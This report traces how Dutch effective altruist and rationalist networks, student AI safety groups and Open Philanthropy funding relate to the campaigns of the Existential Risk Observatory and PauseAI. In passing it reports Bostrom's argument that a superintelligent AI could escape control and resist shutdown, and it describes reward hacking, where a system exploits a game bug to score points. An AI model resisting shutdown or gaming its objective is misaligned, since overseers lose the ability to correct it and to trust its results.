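# Effective altruist and rationalist networks behind AI-risk advocacy in the Netherlands

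## What effective altruism, rationalism and AI-risk advocacy are

Two organisations in the Netherlands campaign publicly about the danger that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity. The Existential Risk Observatory (ERO), a foundation in Amsterdam, has tried to bring the subject into public debate since May 2021. PauseAI, which the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht in May 2023, protests and lobbies for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. When they started, the country already had effective altruist groups and a circle of rationalists, two communities that had discussed the same danger for years. This report examines how much the campaigns owe to those communities.

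Effective altruists, rationalists and AI-risk advocates use the term existential risk for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The second case includes a world in which people survive but can never recover. The term covers nuclear war and engineered pandemics as well as AI.

### Effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, and who act on their conclusions through careers, donations and projects. Its roots go back at least to a 1972 essay by the philosopher Peter Singer, but its main organisations date from the 2000s and 2010s, according to the EA Forum's *History of effective altruism*. According to the movement's FAQ, *Frequent questions & honest objections*, it has no membership or central authority, though the Centre for Effective Altruism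 (CEA) runs conferences and supports local groups. Effective altruists compare problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. They most often focus on global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks.

Effective altruists took up AI risk gradually. They began largely with global poverty, where they could rank charities by what a donation achieved. Some then argued that people who do not exist yet should count too, a view that became known as longtermism. If N people could live in the future, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by a small fraction p saves p × N lives in expectation. N may be so large that this exceeds the number of lives any malaria charity could save, even when p is tiny. But nobody can measure p. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) quotes one effective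 altruist who called such figures "kind of like magic numbers". Funders moved more slowly than philosophers. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, declined to recommend a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small institute worried about AI, because few people who ought to know the subject endorsed its work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder linked to the movement (called Coefficient Giving since late 2025), reversed that judgement. Karnofsky credited the change to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with such risks. Between 2016 and 2023, Taillandier and colleagues report, Open Philanthropy directed more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus. Meanwhile 80,000 Hours, which advises people on "high-impact careers", offered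 a way in for people who could give time but not large sums of money.

Not all effective altruists agreed with putting preventing extinction ahead of reducing poverty. Singer himself had reservations, and several people whom Taillandier and her co-authors interviewed described a gap between the movement's leaders and its ordinary supporters.

### The rationalist community

The rationalist community consists of the people and meetups around the website LessWrong and related blogs. EA Forum's *Rationality community* lists the community's interests as Bayesian epistemology (how much to revise a belief given new evidence), cognitive bias and existential risk, and names the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander as its main influences.

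In rationalism, the interest in AI came before the community. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute now called MIRI in 2000 to speed up the arrival of advanced AI, and only later came to see the technology as a danger. Around 2001 he started a mailing list, and the way people on it reasoned exasperated him. According to LessWrong's own history, he tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, failed, and withdrew to work on AI safety directly. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he began teaching the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research required, so that other people could take it up. He did this first on a group blog, Overcoming Bias, and then, from 2009, on LessWrong. Many readers came for the essays on bias and discovered the argument about AI while reading them.

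The two communities overlap heavily, and some people belong to both. Effective altruism is concerned with how to use time or money and rationalism with how to think, so a person can care about either without the other. Effective altruist organisations have boards, budgets and grants, while a rationalist group may leave little record beyond blog posts and meetup announcements. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the overlapping communities have now merged into a single "epistemic community", with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. That may well be true of American universities and technology companies, but the merger was less complete in the Netherlands in 2017. The founders of the national effective altruism charity listed the LessWrong group in Amsterdam among the outside networks they had approached, and no significant collaboration followed.

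Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* belongs to the literature of both effective altruism and rationalism. Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued that a machine far better than people at reasoning and planning could escape human control, and that gathering resources and resisting shutdown would help such a system achieve almost any goal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to him and Yudkowsky. Campaigners who make Bostrom's argument may have learned it in an effective altruist reading group, on LessWrong or by reading the book on their own, and their use of it does not show which.

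### Research, field-building and advocacy

People who worry about AI do three kinds of work, which outsiders easily confuse because the same people are involved in all three.

AI safety research aims to make AI systems less dangerous, or to work out which rules would make them so. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a much-cited research agenda from 2016, set out five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its target without doing what its designers wanted. Such research is mostly written for other researchers.

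Field-building means recruiting, training and connecting people who might do such work. EA Forum's *Building the field of AI safety* defines it as growing, shaping or otherwise improving AI safety "as an intellectual community". A typical example is AI Safety Fundamentals, a reading-and-discussion course that local groups run in small cohorts. The European and Dutch Networks for AI Safety (ENAIS and DNAIS) are field-building organisations. Effective altruist groups do similar but broader work. EA Netherlands' *EA Netherland's Theory of Change* identifies the main challenge as increasing the number of highly engaged effective altruists in the country, whatever cause they later choose.

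AI-risk advocacy covers attempts to change public opinion or policy on catastrophic AI risk, whether through newspapers, lobbying, events or protest. ERO and PauseAI both do this, though an organisation can combine advocacy with other work. ERO, for instance, also researches which AI threats experts agree on.

For years many effective altruists preferred the first two and kept their distance from public campaigning, partly because of a theory about where impact comes from. *Testing an EA network-building strategy in the Netherlands* (Ellen, 2017) set out the plans of EA Netherlands (EAN), the charity that Remmelt Ellen had just founded with Sjir Hoeijmakers. Ellen argued that a small number of people achieve most of the good, so it is more effective to find and help those people than to reach out to a broad audience, very few of whom will ever become involved. On that view, a newspaper campaign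 is one of the worst uses of a volunteer's time.

When EAN asked for funding in 2017, CEA turned it down. Ellen and Hoeijmakers (2017) report that CEA's staff doubted the pair's ability to carry out their strategy. The staff also feared mistakes in promoting effective altruism, including "dilution of ideas" and the unilateralist's curse, in which several groups can each act alone and the most optimistic one goes ahead even if most of the others judge the action harmful. These fears were about promoting effective altruism, not about warning of extinction, so the refusal is good evidence of a cautious culture but only indirect evidence of a view on AI campaigns.

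Will Petillo, who welcomes new volunteers at PauseAI, told the podcast Into AI Safety in May 2025 that the AI-safety field had made little effort to reach the public before the campaign began. He said people in the field thought the subject was too complicated, or feared that a half-informed public would push the work in the wrong direction. Petillo now rejects that position, so his account of it may not be fair, but he once held a version of it himself, since he first joined PauseAI's online chat because he was afraid its protests would backfire.

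Busy researchers can neglect public communication without being hostile to campaigning, and this probably also explains a good deal of the neglect. When the Existential Risk Observatory introduced itself to effective altruists, it wrote that most researchers understandably put excellent research first, which left communication with a general audience particularly neglected. The word "neglected" was well chosen for these readers, since neglect is one of the three things effective altruists look for in a problem.

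### The Dutch organisations, 2017 to 2026

- January 2017: Ellen and Hoeijmakers register EAN as a charity, with support from Effective Giving, a network of large donors.
- May 2017: EAN launches in public with a talk by Peter Singer. At a session on AI safety a participant shares his idea for an online course, which becomes RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence).
- May 2021: ERO starts in Amsterdam. Its founder is Otto Barten, an energy engineer who, in the words of his OECD profile, *Otto Barten*, had come to see existential risks as "even more important than climate".
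- 2022: EAN hires two full-time community builders, and the number of university groups rises from 1 to 13, according to *Updates from the Dutch EA community*.
- May 2023: Meindertsma founds PauseAI in Utrecht. The first protest, as PauseAI's *About Us* relates, takes place outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.
- November 2023: PauseAI protests outside the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
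- April 2026: PauseAI condemns an attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had been active on its Discord chat server, but Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports the group's statement that he was never a member.
- 2026: EAN still runs a shared calendar for local groups. On the events site Meetup, Effective Altruism Netherlands lists 253 past gatherings.

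### People, money and ideas

A timeline can make it look as if each entry caused the next, so the same three questions apply to every case. Did people, money or ideas pass from the network to the campaign? What document shows that they did? Would the campaign probably have existed without them?

People are hard to trace because effective altruism keeps no list of members and the labels people use change. *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes many former effective altruists who now call themselves simply people working on AI safety. What someone did, such as organising a group, taking a course or sitting on a board, is therefore better evidence than what they call themselves. Financial support is easiest to trace, through annual accounts and lists of grants, and it includes smaller things such as a volunteer stipend or a free desk.

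The influence of ideas is the hardest to trace, because anyone can read Bostrom's book and everything written since without joining a group or receiving a grant. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Meindertsma had spent several years reading about AI safety before he founded PauseAI, which is good evidence that the ideas reached him but doesn't show membership or funding. Ideas alone also don't turn someone into a campaigner. Petillo read Yudkowsky on LessWrong ten or fifteen years before his interview, found it interesting but was not wholly persuaded, and went on making video games. He became involved only after ChatGPT appeared.

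Whether a campaign would have existed without outside support is always a matter of judgement, though timing helps. If a founder had already left a job and held a protest when the first grant arrived, the grant cannot explain why the campaign began, though it may explain why it grew. Support also matters more when the campaign could not easily have found a substitute, so a first salary that no other funder would have paid matters much more than a free meeting room in a city full of cheap ones.

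Acquaintance is weak evidence that the effective altruist network produced a campaign, though it is the evidence people cite first. Few people in the Netherlands worked on extinction risk from AI in these years, and they had every reason to contact each other. To illustrate with invented numbers, a founder might have a 95 per cent chance of knowing some effective altruists if the network had produced the campaign, and an 80 per cent chance if it had not. Learning that the founder knew some would then raise the probability that the network produced the campaign from 50 per cent to only about 54 per cent. A founding grant from an effective altruist funder would be stronger evidence. If such grants appeared in 30 per cent of the campaigns that the network produced and 3 per cent of the others, finding one would raise the probability from 50 per cent to about 91 per cent.

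PauseAI and ERO cooperate, and Barten has announced a website they built together, TakeOverBench.com, which tracks how close AI is to being able to seize control. But a link between people who met through campaigning doesn't explain how they became campaigners. A direct link to Remmelt Ellen, a co-founder of the Dutch effective altruism charity EAN, doesn't explain this either. The host of Petillo's interview thanked Ellen on air for putting the two of them in touch, so Ellen knew Petillo, a leading PauseAI volunteer, well enough to recommend him by 2025, but PauseAI was already two years old by then.

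## Effective Altruism Netherlands and its local groups

When Remmelt Ellen and Sjir Hoeijmakers registered EAN in January 2017, the charity had a three-person board and nominally employed both founders full-time. Ellen said they were still raising money for their own salaries. After CEA turned them down that year, they decided that their incomes should not depend on outside funding. They budgeted €575 a month for 2018, including €300 for volunteer payments to themselves. Hoeijmakers planned to live on income from consulting, speaking and writing. Ellen was living on student loans and looking for part-time work that paid at least €800 a month.

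The founders spent their first year working out what a national organisation was for. They began by supporting volunteer projects, but found few people able to lead them. They then hoped to work with five specialised networks by October 2017. They did not manage this, and concluded that the country had too few skilled and committed effective altruists to fill such networks. One of the first volunteer projects was an outreach campaign, but the strategy Ellen published later that year left campaigns to others. EAN would not itself run a campaign to promote recommended charities or do research into lobbying the Dutch government, although people in its networks could. The founders saw EAN as a source of introductions, and it would bring AI safety researchers and policy people together at an event.

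Growth was slow for the next four years. At the end of 2021 the country had one city group and one university group, the Positive Impact Society Erasmus (PISE) in Rotterdam. Joris P, who later headed CEA's university groups team, helped to start PISE in 2020. According to one account, another of its founders had been interested in effective altruism since 2016 but had not realised that anyone was allowed to start a group, and went ahead once EAN approved.

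### How one university group became thirteen

In February 2022, EAN hired two full-time community builders, who set out to start an effective altruism group at every Dutch university. EAN's *How to kick-start 10 university groups in 6 months* describes the method. The staff looked for one or two students at each university who already knew the subject. They found 20 founders: five through their own contacts, five through effective altruists abroad, three from a national course, three among social media followers, and four who wrote in unprompted. The founders then put up posters, held an introductory event and ran a four-week reading-and-discussion course, which effective altruists call a fellowship.

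Local groups could start quickly. In Eindhoven, EAN's staff first spoke to a founder on 4 May 2022. By 20 May the new group had a table on campus with flyers and free books, and its course began on 6 June.

EAN gave each group a small seed grant of €750. It later advised other countries to give about €2,000, because registering a foundation with a Dutch notary alone could cost €500 to €800. EAN also offered regular calls, speakers and a retreat for organisers. After a few months it handed the groups over to CEA's University Group Accelerator Program, which provided a mentor, a stipend and a plan for the first semester. It also helped that sitting on the board of a Dutch student association carries some status. In PISE's first year, about a third of subcommittee members had never taken the introductory course or anything like it, and had joined because they wanted to organise things.

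EA Netherlands cut much of the longtermist content to fit the course into four weeks, and suspected that this had reduced students' interest in longtermism. The cut suggests that the course was not meant to recruit people to worry about AI.

*Updates from the Dutch EA community*, which EAN published in May 2023, gives the results for the year:

| | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory course completions | 45 | about 400 |
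| University groups | 1 | 13 |
| City groups | 1 | 3 |
| Newsletter subscribers at year's end | 670 | about 1,500 |
| Community-building volunteers | about 10 | about 50 |
| New AI safety groups or teams | 0 | 3 |
| New alternative-protein groups or teams | 0 | 1 |
| New Giving What We Can pledges | about 50 | about 40 |

These are EAN's own figures, from a post that its writers called "very messy" and wrote partly with ChatGPT. Local groups also counted differently. Rotterdam's total covers students who attended more than 80 per cent of sessions, while The Hague and Eindhoven included people still taking the course. The growth was certainly large, but the summary's "nearly tenfold" is more precise than these counts allow.

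New Giving What We Can pledges, shown in the last row of the table, fell slightly in the year that course completions multiplied. Pledgers promise a share of their income, usually a tenth, to effective charities, which is a much larger commitment than a few evenings of discussion. EAN had become very good at introducing students to effective altruism, but it was too early to know how many would act on it.

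A commenter on EAN's account of its method had seen a similar burst of activity in his own city vanish after one semester. EAN replied that there was a 75 per cent chance that at least seven of the new groups would still be active in 2024. *EA Netherlands* (Herbert and mariekedev, 2026), a review of the year by EAN's two co-directors, reports that by 2025 EAN was supporting about 16 active groups and 40 organisers. That count mixes university groups with others, so it doesn't show whether that prediction came true, but the network clearly did not collapse. However, only about 200 people in the Netherlands completed an introductory course in 2024 and about 250 in 2025, down from 400 in 2022.

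### Money after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors, and the collapse deprived the movement of money and damaged its reputation. The effect on EAN is hard to isolate. Its update of May 2023 mentions critical press articles but not FTX, and the organisation kept its paid staff. CEA reports that engagement with its own programmes declined moderately for two years before growing by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, and the Dutch course figures fit that pattern. FTX probably explains some of the decline, but another reason might be that the new groups had already reached the students who were easiest to attract in their first year.

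The later accounts do show how much EAN depends on CEA, the funder that once refused it. In its latest grant period EAN spent about €197,000, including €135,000 for two co-directors who each worked four days a week. Evaluation cost €20,000 and marketing €18,000. CEA paid about €181,000 more for a conference in December 2025. Herbert and mariekedev name CEA's community-building grants, its conference grants and the EA Infrastructure Fund, which they also count as CEA's, as EAN's main sources of income. Some local groups also get money directly from the same sources. Effective Altruism Eindhoven's *Our Mission* lists CEA and Open Philanthropy as the group's funders.

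This dependence shapes what EAN counts as success. According to EAN's theory of change, CEA asks for an annual report with 12 case studies of people who did something useful after contact with EAN. This format suits career changes and new pledges but has no place for a newspaper article about extinction, even a valuable one with a hundred thousand readers.

EAN's position in 2026 is solid, but its staffing and funding are not secure. It estimates that about 750 people are actively involved in the Dutch community. Their median age is 32, so students no longer dominate. An EAN-commissioned survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities suggests that only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of the Dutch population really know what effective altruism is. One of EAN's two co-directors is leaving, and it hoped to have new staff by the middle of the year. It has also begun to look for other sources of income.

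### The conferences

In many countries, local effective altruists run EAGx conferences with CEA's support. The Netherlands has hosted effective altruist conferences since the late 2010s, and the one in Rotterdam on 4–6 November 2022 was the high point of the boom. More than 650 people attended, and they gave it the highest recommendation score of any European conference since CEA's records began in 2018. PISE members came up with the idea for the conference and made up most of the organising team.

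The two organisers of the Eindhoven group took 16 members to an EAGx conference five days before FTX failed, when funding was easy to get. Most of the members had discovered effective altruism only months earlier. According to Irene and Jelle's *Lessons from taking group members to an EAGx conference*, students attended free and could claim their travel costs. The organisers were unsure whether some members were engaged enough, but encouraged them to apply anyway because a conference so close to home was rare.

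The next conference was smaller. *Applications are open for EAGxUtrecht 2024!* advertised about 700 participants for July of that year, but about 380 came. Amsterdam drew 517 in December 2025, 53 per cent of them at their first EAGx, and the cost per head fell from €586 to €387. Herbert writes in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025 what we learned* that the conference has improved on every measure since the organisers rebuilt it after 2022. That is fair as a comparison with Utrecht, but attendance in Amsterdam was still about a fifth below Rotterdam's. Herbert had no confirmed funding for a conference in 2026 or 2027.

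### Rutger Bregman and the giving organisations

The best-known Dutch supporter of effective altruism in these years was Rutger Bregman, a historian and best-selling writer. EAN does not claim to have persuaded him. An EAN staff member commented under the May 2023 update that Bregman had mostly followed his own curiosity, and that much of this had happened before the staff member joined EAN.

The student groups did host Bregman, however. Before he had said much about effective altruism in public, a student organiser sent him a "cheeky DM" asking him to do an event and was surprised when he agreed. The student, who was fairly new to organising, booked a 500-seat lecture hall, and organisers from several universities worked together to sell it out. This was very probably the event with about 500 people that the Utrecht group lists among its achievements. Bregman also joined an economist and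 a philosopher at a debate on effective altruism that drew about 375 people, wrote several articles and took part in podcasts. After he linked to EAN on LinkedIn, its following there rose so sharply that staff named the value of a public endorsement as one of their two lessons from the period.

Bregman's support probably did more for effective altruism as a whole than for concern about AI, and the organisations that flourished alongside it focused on giving. The Tien Procent Club (Ten Percent Club), which EAN counts among the groups it helped to establish, attracted hundreds of people to each of its evenings on effective giving and "moral ambition", a phrase Bregman popularised. In the last quarter of 2022, Doneer Effectief (Donate Effectively) opened an online donation platform, which took in more than €700,000 that quarter and reached €1 million on its 233rd day. In 2025 it raised €8 million,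 about 40 times EAN's running costs.

EAN cannot spend any of that money. Doneer Effectief calls itself an independent initiative in its *Profiel van het doel* and passes each gift on to the charity the donor chose. Its *Stichting Effectief Doneren* gives its purpose as the well-being of people, animals and the environment, with charities selected on effective altruist principles. Doneer Effectief handles the largest flow of money in the Dutch movement, but its stated purpose does not mention AI.

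Bregman may still have indirectly pushed EAN a little towards AI. EAN had tried to help people switch careers, with modest results. When the School for Moral Ambition, which Bregman co-founded, began similar work, EAN decided that career switchers no longer needed its help. It moved those resources to supporting researchers and practitioners, and its examples of this support included AI safety retreats.

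### How much of it was about AI

The share depends heavily on which people one counts. Newcomers were mostly offered a broad programme. Apart from Bregman's evening, the largest local event in the 2023 update was a lunch lecture in Eindhoven by the animal advocate Tobias Leenaert, which drew more than 300 listeners. Also in Eindhoven, 31 people took the introductory course and five took AGI Safety Fundamentals, the reading course on AI risk. Rotterdam's student group read six books together, one of which, *The Alignment Problem*, was about AI.

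The Hague's city group stood out for its interest in AI governance, which deals with laws and institutions for AI, perhaps because so many people there work in government or want to. It had 31 people in courses on AI governance, 34 in introductory courses and another four in a course on existential risk. Utrecht's student group had about 15 people taking a course on alternative proteins, and its AI safety offshoot had 22 participants. Organisers in Amsterdam reported persuading a doctoral student to move from making AI more capable to making it safer.

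Conference programmes also covered a mix of topics. *Anna Toso's quick takes* (2024) previewed speakers in Utrecht on founding charities, giving pledges and wild animals. It also listed Alexandra Bos, who founded an incubator for AI safety organisations, but her session was about starting projects of any kind. Of the six speakers in *EAGxAmsterdam speaker announcements* (2025), three spoke about animals or alternatives to meat, two about AI and one about measuring well-being.

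AI is far more prominent among people who went on to change their careers. Herbert and his co-director describe six anonymised community members, chosen to show a range, and three of them ended up in AI safety: one became a researcher, one joined a European policy organisation, and one now co-directs an AI safety group in Amsterdam. EAN also commissioned an evaluation from a British firm, Bath Social & Development Research, whose interviewers did not know which organisation they were evaluating, which guards against leading questions. They spoke to 24 people who had been in contact with EAN over the previous three or four years. Eighteen linked that contact to a concrete change in their work or studies, and the review notes "strong movement into AI safety". However, the evaluation had no comparison group, and some of these people might have gone into AI safety anyway, especially after ChatGPT.

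The figures suggest that EAN introduced people to a range of causes, and that those who got more involved tended to move towards AI. A student who came to one evening probably heard about charity or animals, while someone who stayed for two years and wanted a new career had a good chance of ending up in AI safety. EAN's staff did not have to plan this, because global health charities could use a Dutch graduate's donations straight away, while AI safety was a young field that needed people to work in it.

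### What reached the campaigners

ERO started in May 2021, nine months before EAN hired its full-time community builders, when the country had one or two effective altruist groups. If Otto Barten drew on effective altruism when he started ERO, he did so before the 2022 expansion. PauseAI was founded just after the expansion, in May 2023, in Utrecht, which had an active student group, so EAN's work could have had more influence on it.

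EAN had little money to give to either. Its published spending shows no grants to other organisations apart from the seed grants to student groups. The 2025 review lists spending on staff, evaluation, marketing, an office and support for organisers, with smaller sums for events and running costs.

EAN could offer desk space in its Amsterdam office, which has eight workstations and receives 36 to 39 different visitors a month. EAN paid about €6,000 over the grant period, half the office's cost, and a grant from the EA Infrastructure Fund and fees from co-tenants covered the rest. Each workstation therefore cost roughly €1,500. Saving that amount would help a small foundation but would not determine whether it could exist. The regular users work on AI safety research, effective giving, global health, climate, animal welfare, charity entrepreneurship, policy and grantmaking. The list does not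 include AI campaigning, though a campaigner might well have been counted under "policy".

In 2025 EAN held three AI safety co-working days, with 44 attendances in total. Only 9 per cent of those who came were new to effective altruism, so a campaigner would mostly have met insiders. Herbert and his colleague concede that the days mainly helped people already in the field to coordinate. Such events can be very useful to a campaigner looking for an expert to check a claim or a volunteer who already knows the arguments, but they don't reach the public.

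By then the movement's conferences had also opened up to advocacy. In Amsterdam, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Centre for AI Safety, ran a workshop on winning an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with a plan to mobilise experts and take the matter to the United Nations. This was lobbying, and CEA paid for the programme that included it. The workshop took place four and a half years after ERO began and two and a half years after PauseAI's first protest, so it is better evidence that effective altruists were becoming more open to campaigning than that they had started any campaigns.

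EAN has not claimed the campaigns. In its 2025 review, it credits the community with several new organisations, including an animal advocacy network, the Dutch Network for AI Safety and Aithos, an AI safety research group that came out of a 2024 retreat, but it does not mention ERO or PauseAI. The review summarises an application to renew a grant, so EAN had every reason to mention successes. It might have left out a protest group because the funder was cautious about publicity, and both campaigns were too old to be news in 2025. Still, if EAN had played a large part in founding either one, it would probably have said so in the review.

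EAN's most likely contribution to PauseAI was a larger pool of possible volunteers. In the year before the campaign began, about 400 people in the Netherlands finished an introductory course, and dozens went on to courses about AI. ERO had no such pool in 2021, when only 45 people finished the course.

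## University AI safety groups and the attempts to coordinate them

By the autumn of 2023, students and researchers at at least six Dutch universities had started AI safety groups. They taught a course on the dangers of advanced AI, organised hackathons and invited speakers. Several of the groups had grown out of effective altruist student groups, and their organisers sought people who would take the danger seriously enough to change their plans. If effective altruism supplied ERO or PauseAI with people, these groups are an obvious place to look for them.

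### How a group starts

A typical group begins inside an effective altruist student group, when a few members care more about AI than about malaria or factory farming. They form a subgroup and recruit a first cohort for AI Safety Fundamentals (AISF), a reading-and-discussion course. People who finish the course want something else to do, so the organisers add hackathons and talks. Later, the organisers seek recognition from the university, such as a mention on its website or a place in its courses.

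Jelle Donders, then a student of biomedical engineering, says in his EA Forum profile that he founded the effective altruist groups in Eindhoven and Tilburg and "their respective AI safety groups". The effective altruist and AI safety groups were hard to tell apart. Eindhoven's AI safety team taught the technical version of AISF, while Effective Altruism Tilburg, rather than a separate AI group, ran the governance version. EAN, the national charity, had helped start Eindhoven's effective altruist group in 2022, so it was only one step removed from the AI safety group there.

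The organisers also borrowed from each other, so a student could start a group by copying an existing description, downloading the reading list and putting up posters. On the EA Forum, the Eindhoven AI Safety Team and the Tilburg AI Safety Initiative used identical sentences to offer "a platform to learn about and discuss potential risks" and warn that AI could be the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) used almost the same opening.

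Finding students to start groups was hard. *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, an appeal about American universities, says that new groups depend on "an ultra-rare student stepping up with little initial guidance". Only 37 of the top 100 universities in the United States had a group. EAN had already looked for founders of effective altruist groups in 2022, and some of the people it helped could then also start an AI safety group. This may be the most useful thing EAN did for AI safety in the Netherlands.

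Organisers' standard reason for working at universities appears in *AI Safety University Groups*, which calls students a major source of potential talent because they are still choosing a career. It adds that most students had never heard of AI safety, even among those interested in AI. This is an argument for field-building, since a campaigner would be just as concerned about people outside universities who had never heard of it.

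AI Safety Initiative Groningen's *Applications for our Technical and Governance AI Safety courses have opened* advertised a free eight-week course at roughly four hours a week, about as much time in total as a small university module. Participants first discussed whether there are good reasons to think AI could cause a catastrophe, and then studied technical or political remedies. Delft AI Safety Initiative's application form, *AI Safety Fundamentals*, described its course as covering risks to whole societies from highly capable systems, in contrast to more conventional teaching on subjects such as self-driving cars.

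Anyone who finished the course would have known the case for extinction risk well, as campaign volunteers need to. But the Groningen organisers also advertised readings from DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the companies whose most advanced work PauseAI wants to stop. A course like this could lead someone to join a protest or to apply for a job at OpenAI.

### Delft

Jan Wehner, a master's student in computer science, started the Delft AI Safety Initiative (DAISI) with four other students around the end of 2022. When the university magazine Delta interviewed him for *Humans of TU Delft* the following spring, the group was about four months old and had 20 to 30 active people. It was teaching the AISF course for the second time, had held two hackathons, and met every week to discuss one topic in depth.

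Wehner was excited about AI before he became worried about it. He said the five organisers had met through their shared interest in the subject. As an example of reward hacking, he described an AI that exploits a bug in a video game to collect points and never learns to play. He feared that much more capable systems could do the same with catastrophic results.

At one hackathon, participants competed for prize money by trying to invent tests that would show whether an AI system is safe to release, since good tests did not exist. Events like this suited a technical university, and the Delft group became by far the most active Dutch group in hackathons.

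The interview appeared about a week after an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of powerful systems for at least six months. *Delta* added a note that several TU Delft academics had signed the letter, including Jeroen van den Hoven, a professor of ethics and technology. Wehner also wanted caution, but he planned to pursue it through research. The best-known call for a pause in Delft that spring therefore came from Van den Hoven rather than the student group, and PauseAI did not yet exist.

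### Groningen

AISIG is probably a little older. Populer's *AI Safety Initiative Groningen*, a weak source because it copies a company profile, dates it to 2022. Six of the 16 people the group later listed on its team studied law, mostly technology law, which gave it different interests from Delft. It held a gathering on AI regulation in June 2023, and its *Get Involved* page lists an evening on workplace surveillance with a speaker on workers' privacy under EU law.

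The AI Safety Initiative Groningen eventually replaced the older version of AISF with a course from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. The group explains on its Substack that the new course covers more, adding malicious use, accidents and "enfeeblement", in which people come to depend on machines for everything, to the loss of control over AI. It teaches the course in two cohorts, one for technical students and one for law students.

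AI Safety Initiative Groningen also tried to keep people involved after the course. Its *Research & Discussion Groups* describes meetings of about two hours every other week, in cafes and offices. The organisers hoped the meetings would produce something usable, from a blog post to a publication.

The AI Safety Initiative Groningen has been careful to say that the University of Groningen has nothing to do with its courses. It states this directly in a notice on a later course page, where it promises a certificate to those who finish. The group could use the university's lecture halls and teach its students without the university vouching for the courses.

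### Amsterdam

The AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam (AISA) got much closer to its university. PhD students at the University of Amsterdam (UvA) founded it in September 2023, according to *Initiative for safe Artificial Intelligence at UvA marks 1 year anniversary* (Stoop, 2024). One of them, Leonard Bereska, described a "wake-up call" after ChatGPT arrived and UvA researchers signed a public letter on the dangers of AI. In this account, the group did not begin as an offshoot of an effective altruist group. Some of the founders may have known effective altruists, but events in 2023 were enough to alarm people who worked on AI every day.

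Bereska personally asked lecturers to make room for AI safety in their courses, and was surprised by how willing they were. Within a year the group grew from a handful of researchers to 60 students and PhD students. He had expected interest from researchers, but students were the most concerned. Bereska said that a year earlier, open academic debate at the UvA about systems that sound like science fiction was unheard of.

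The university has since given the group some recognition. The *Local AI Initiatives* page of the University of Amsterdam's unit of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists an AI safety initiative beside long-standing seminars on linguistics and information retrieval. AI Safety Amsterdam describes itself on its website as affiliated with the university. One of its advisers, Patrik Bartak, had earlier coordinated the Delft group and led its reading groups.

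In early 2026 AI Safety Amsterdam offered a technical course and a governance course, both using a curriculum from BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. It also had a few master's students working on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network. Supervisors were still scarce, and its Research Hub, set up to match students with researchers, lists only one, along with one project that is still in progress.

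### Utrecht

Utrecht matters here because Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI there. AI Safety Utrecht, a student group, probably grew out of the AI safety offshoot of the effective altruist student group, and its events were oriented towards research. Sixty-two people attended its *AISU Safety Research Talk*, in person or online, where Dmitrii Krasheninnikov of Anthropic described safety research at a leading AI company. The organisers wanted to attract students and young researchers with a technical background. Being in the same city is not evidence that PauseAI and AI Safety Utrecht shared members, though they could easily have done so.

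### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy funded some of this work. The AI Safety Initiative Groningen (AISIG) received a grant after a written application and an online interview, but does not state the amount. It published the terms because it knew that outside money is sensitive at a university. The grant was for people who run student groups on "topics relevant to improving the long-term future", and could be spent on, for example, reading groups, career workshops, research, retreats, talks and events. In return, AISIG had to send Open Philanthropy one report of at least two paragraphs.

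AISIG also listed reasons to distrust Open Philanthropy's money. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, had invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for most of its existence, is married to Anthropic's co-founder Daniela Amodei. When Open Philanthropy made a grant to OpenAI, it also received a seat on the company's board. Some critics feared that Open Philanthropy was using its wealth to steer research and policy towards the dangers of future AI and away from the harms AI already causes. AISIG found innocent explanations more convincing and decided to accept the money.

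AISIG's argument that the grant has no strings attached is reasonable but incomplete. Two paragraphs give the funder little control over the group, but a funder can also shape a field by choosing which groups to support. AISIG almost says this itself when it explains that Open Philanthropy is inclined to support it because catastrophic risk is one of the funder's priorities. A student group on discrimination by algorithms would have had less chance of a grant. This kind of selection determines which groups can afford activities such as retreats, even though it doesn't change anyone's mind.

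The list of permitted activities did not include protest or lobbying. These activities were only examples, so a grantee might have asked for an exception, but anyone reading the list would have understood that Open Philanthropy was paying for education.

Open Philanthropy funded Donders as an individual. His profile describes a year of community building on the grant, between his bachelor's degree and a master's in the philosophy of data. A salary for a student between degrees costs little for a large foundation, but it can matter a lot in a country with a few unpaid organisers. Donders might have started his groups without the grant, as Wehner did in Delft, but he could hardly have given them as much time.

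Retreats were the other use of the money. Participants at a 2022 retreat created a WhatsApp community called AI Safety Netherlands, which had 115 members by November 2023. Open Philanthropy's *EA Netherlands AI Safety Retreat* records a $25,000 grant to EAN for a multi-day retreat. The grant may have paid for the 2022 retreat or a later one.

These were small sums for Open Philanthropy, which recommended $886,285 in October 2024 for a single organisation that advises and trains AI safety groups, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*. By then Open Philanthropy had begun funding such groups in their own right.

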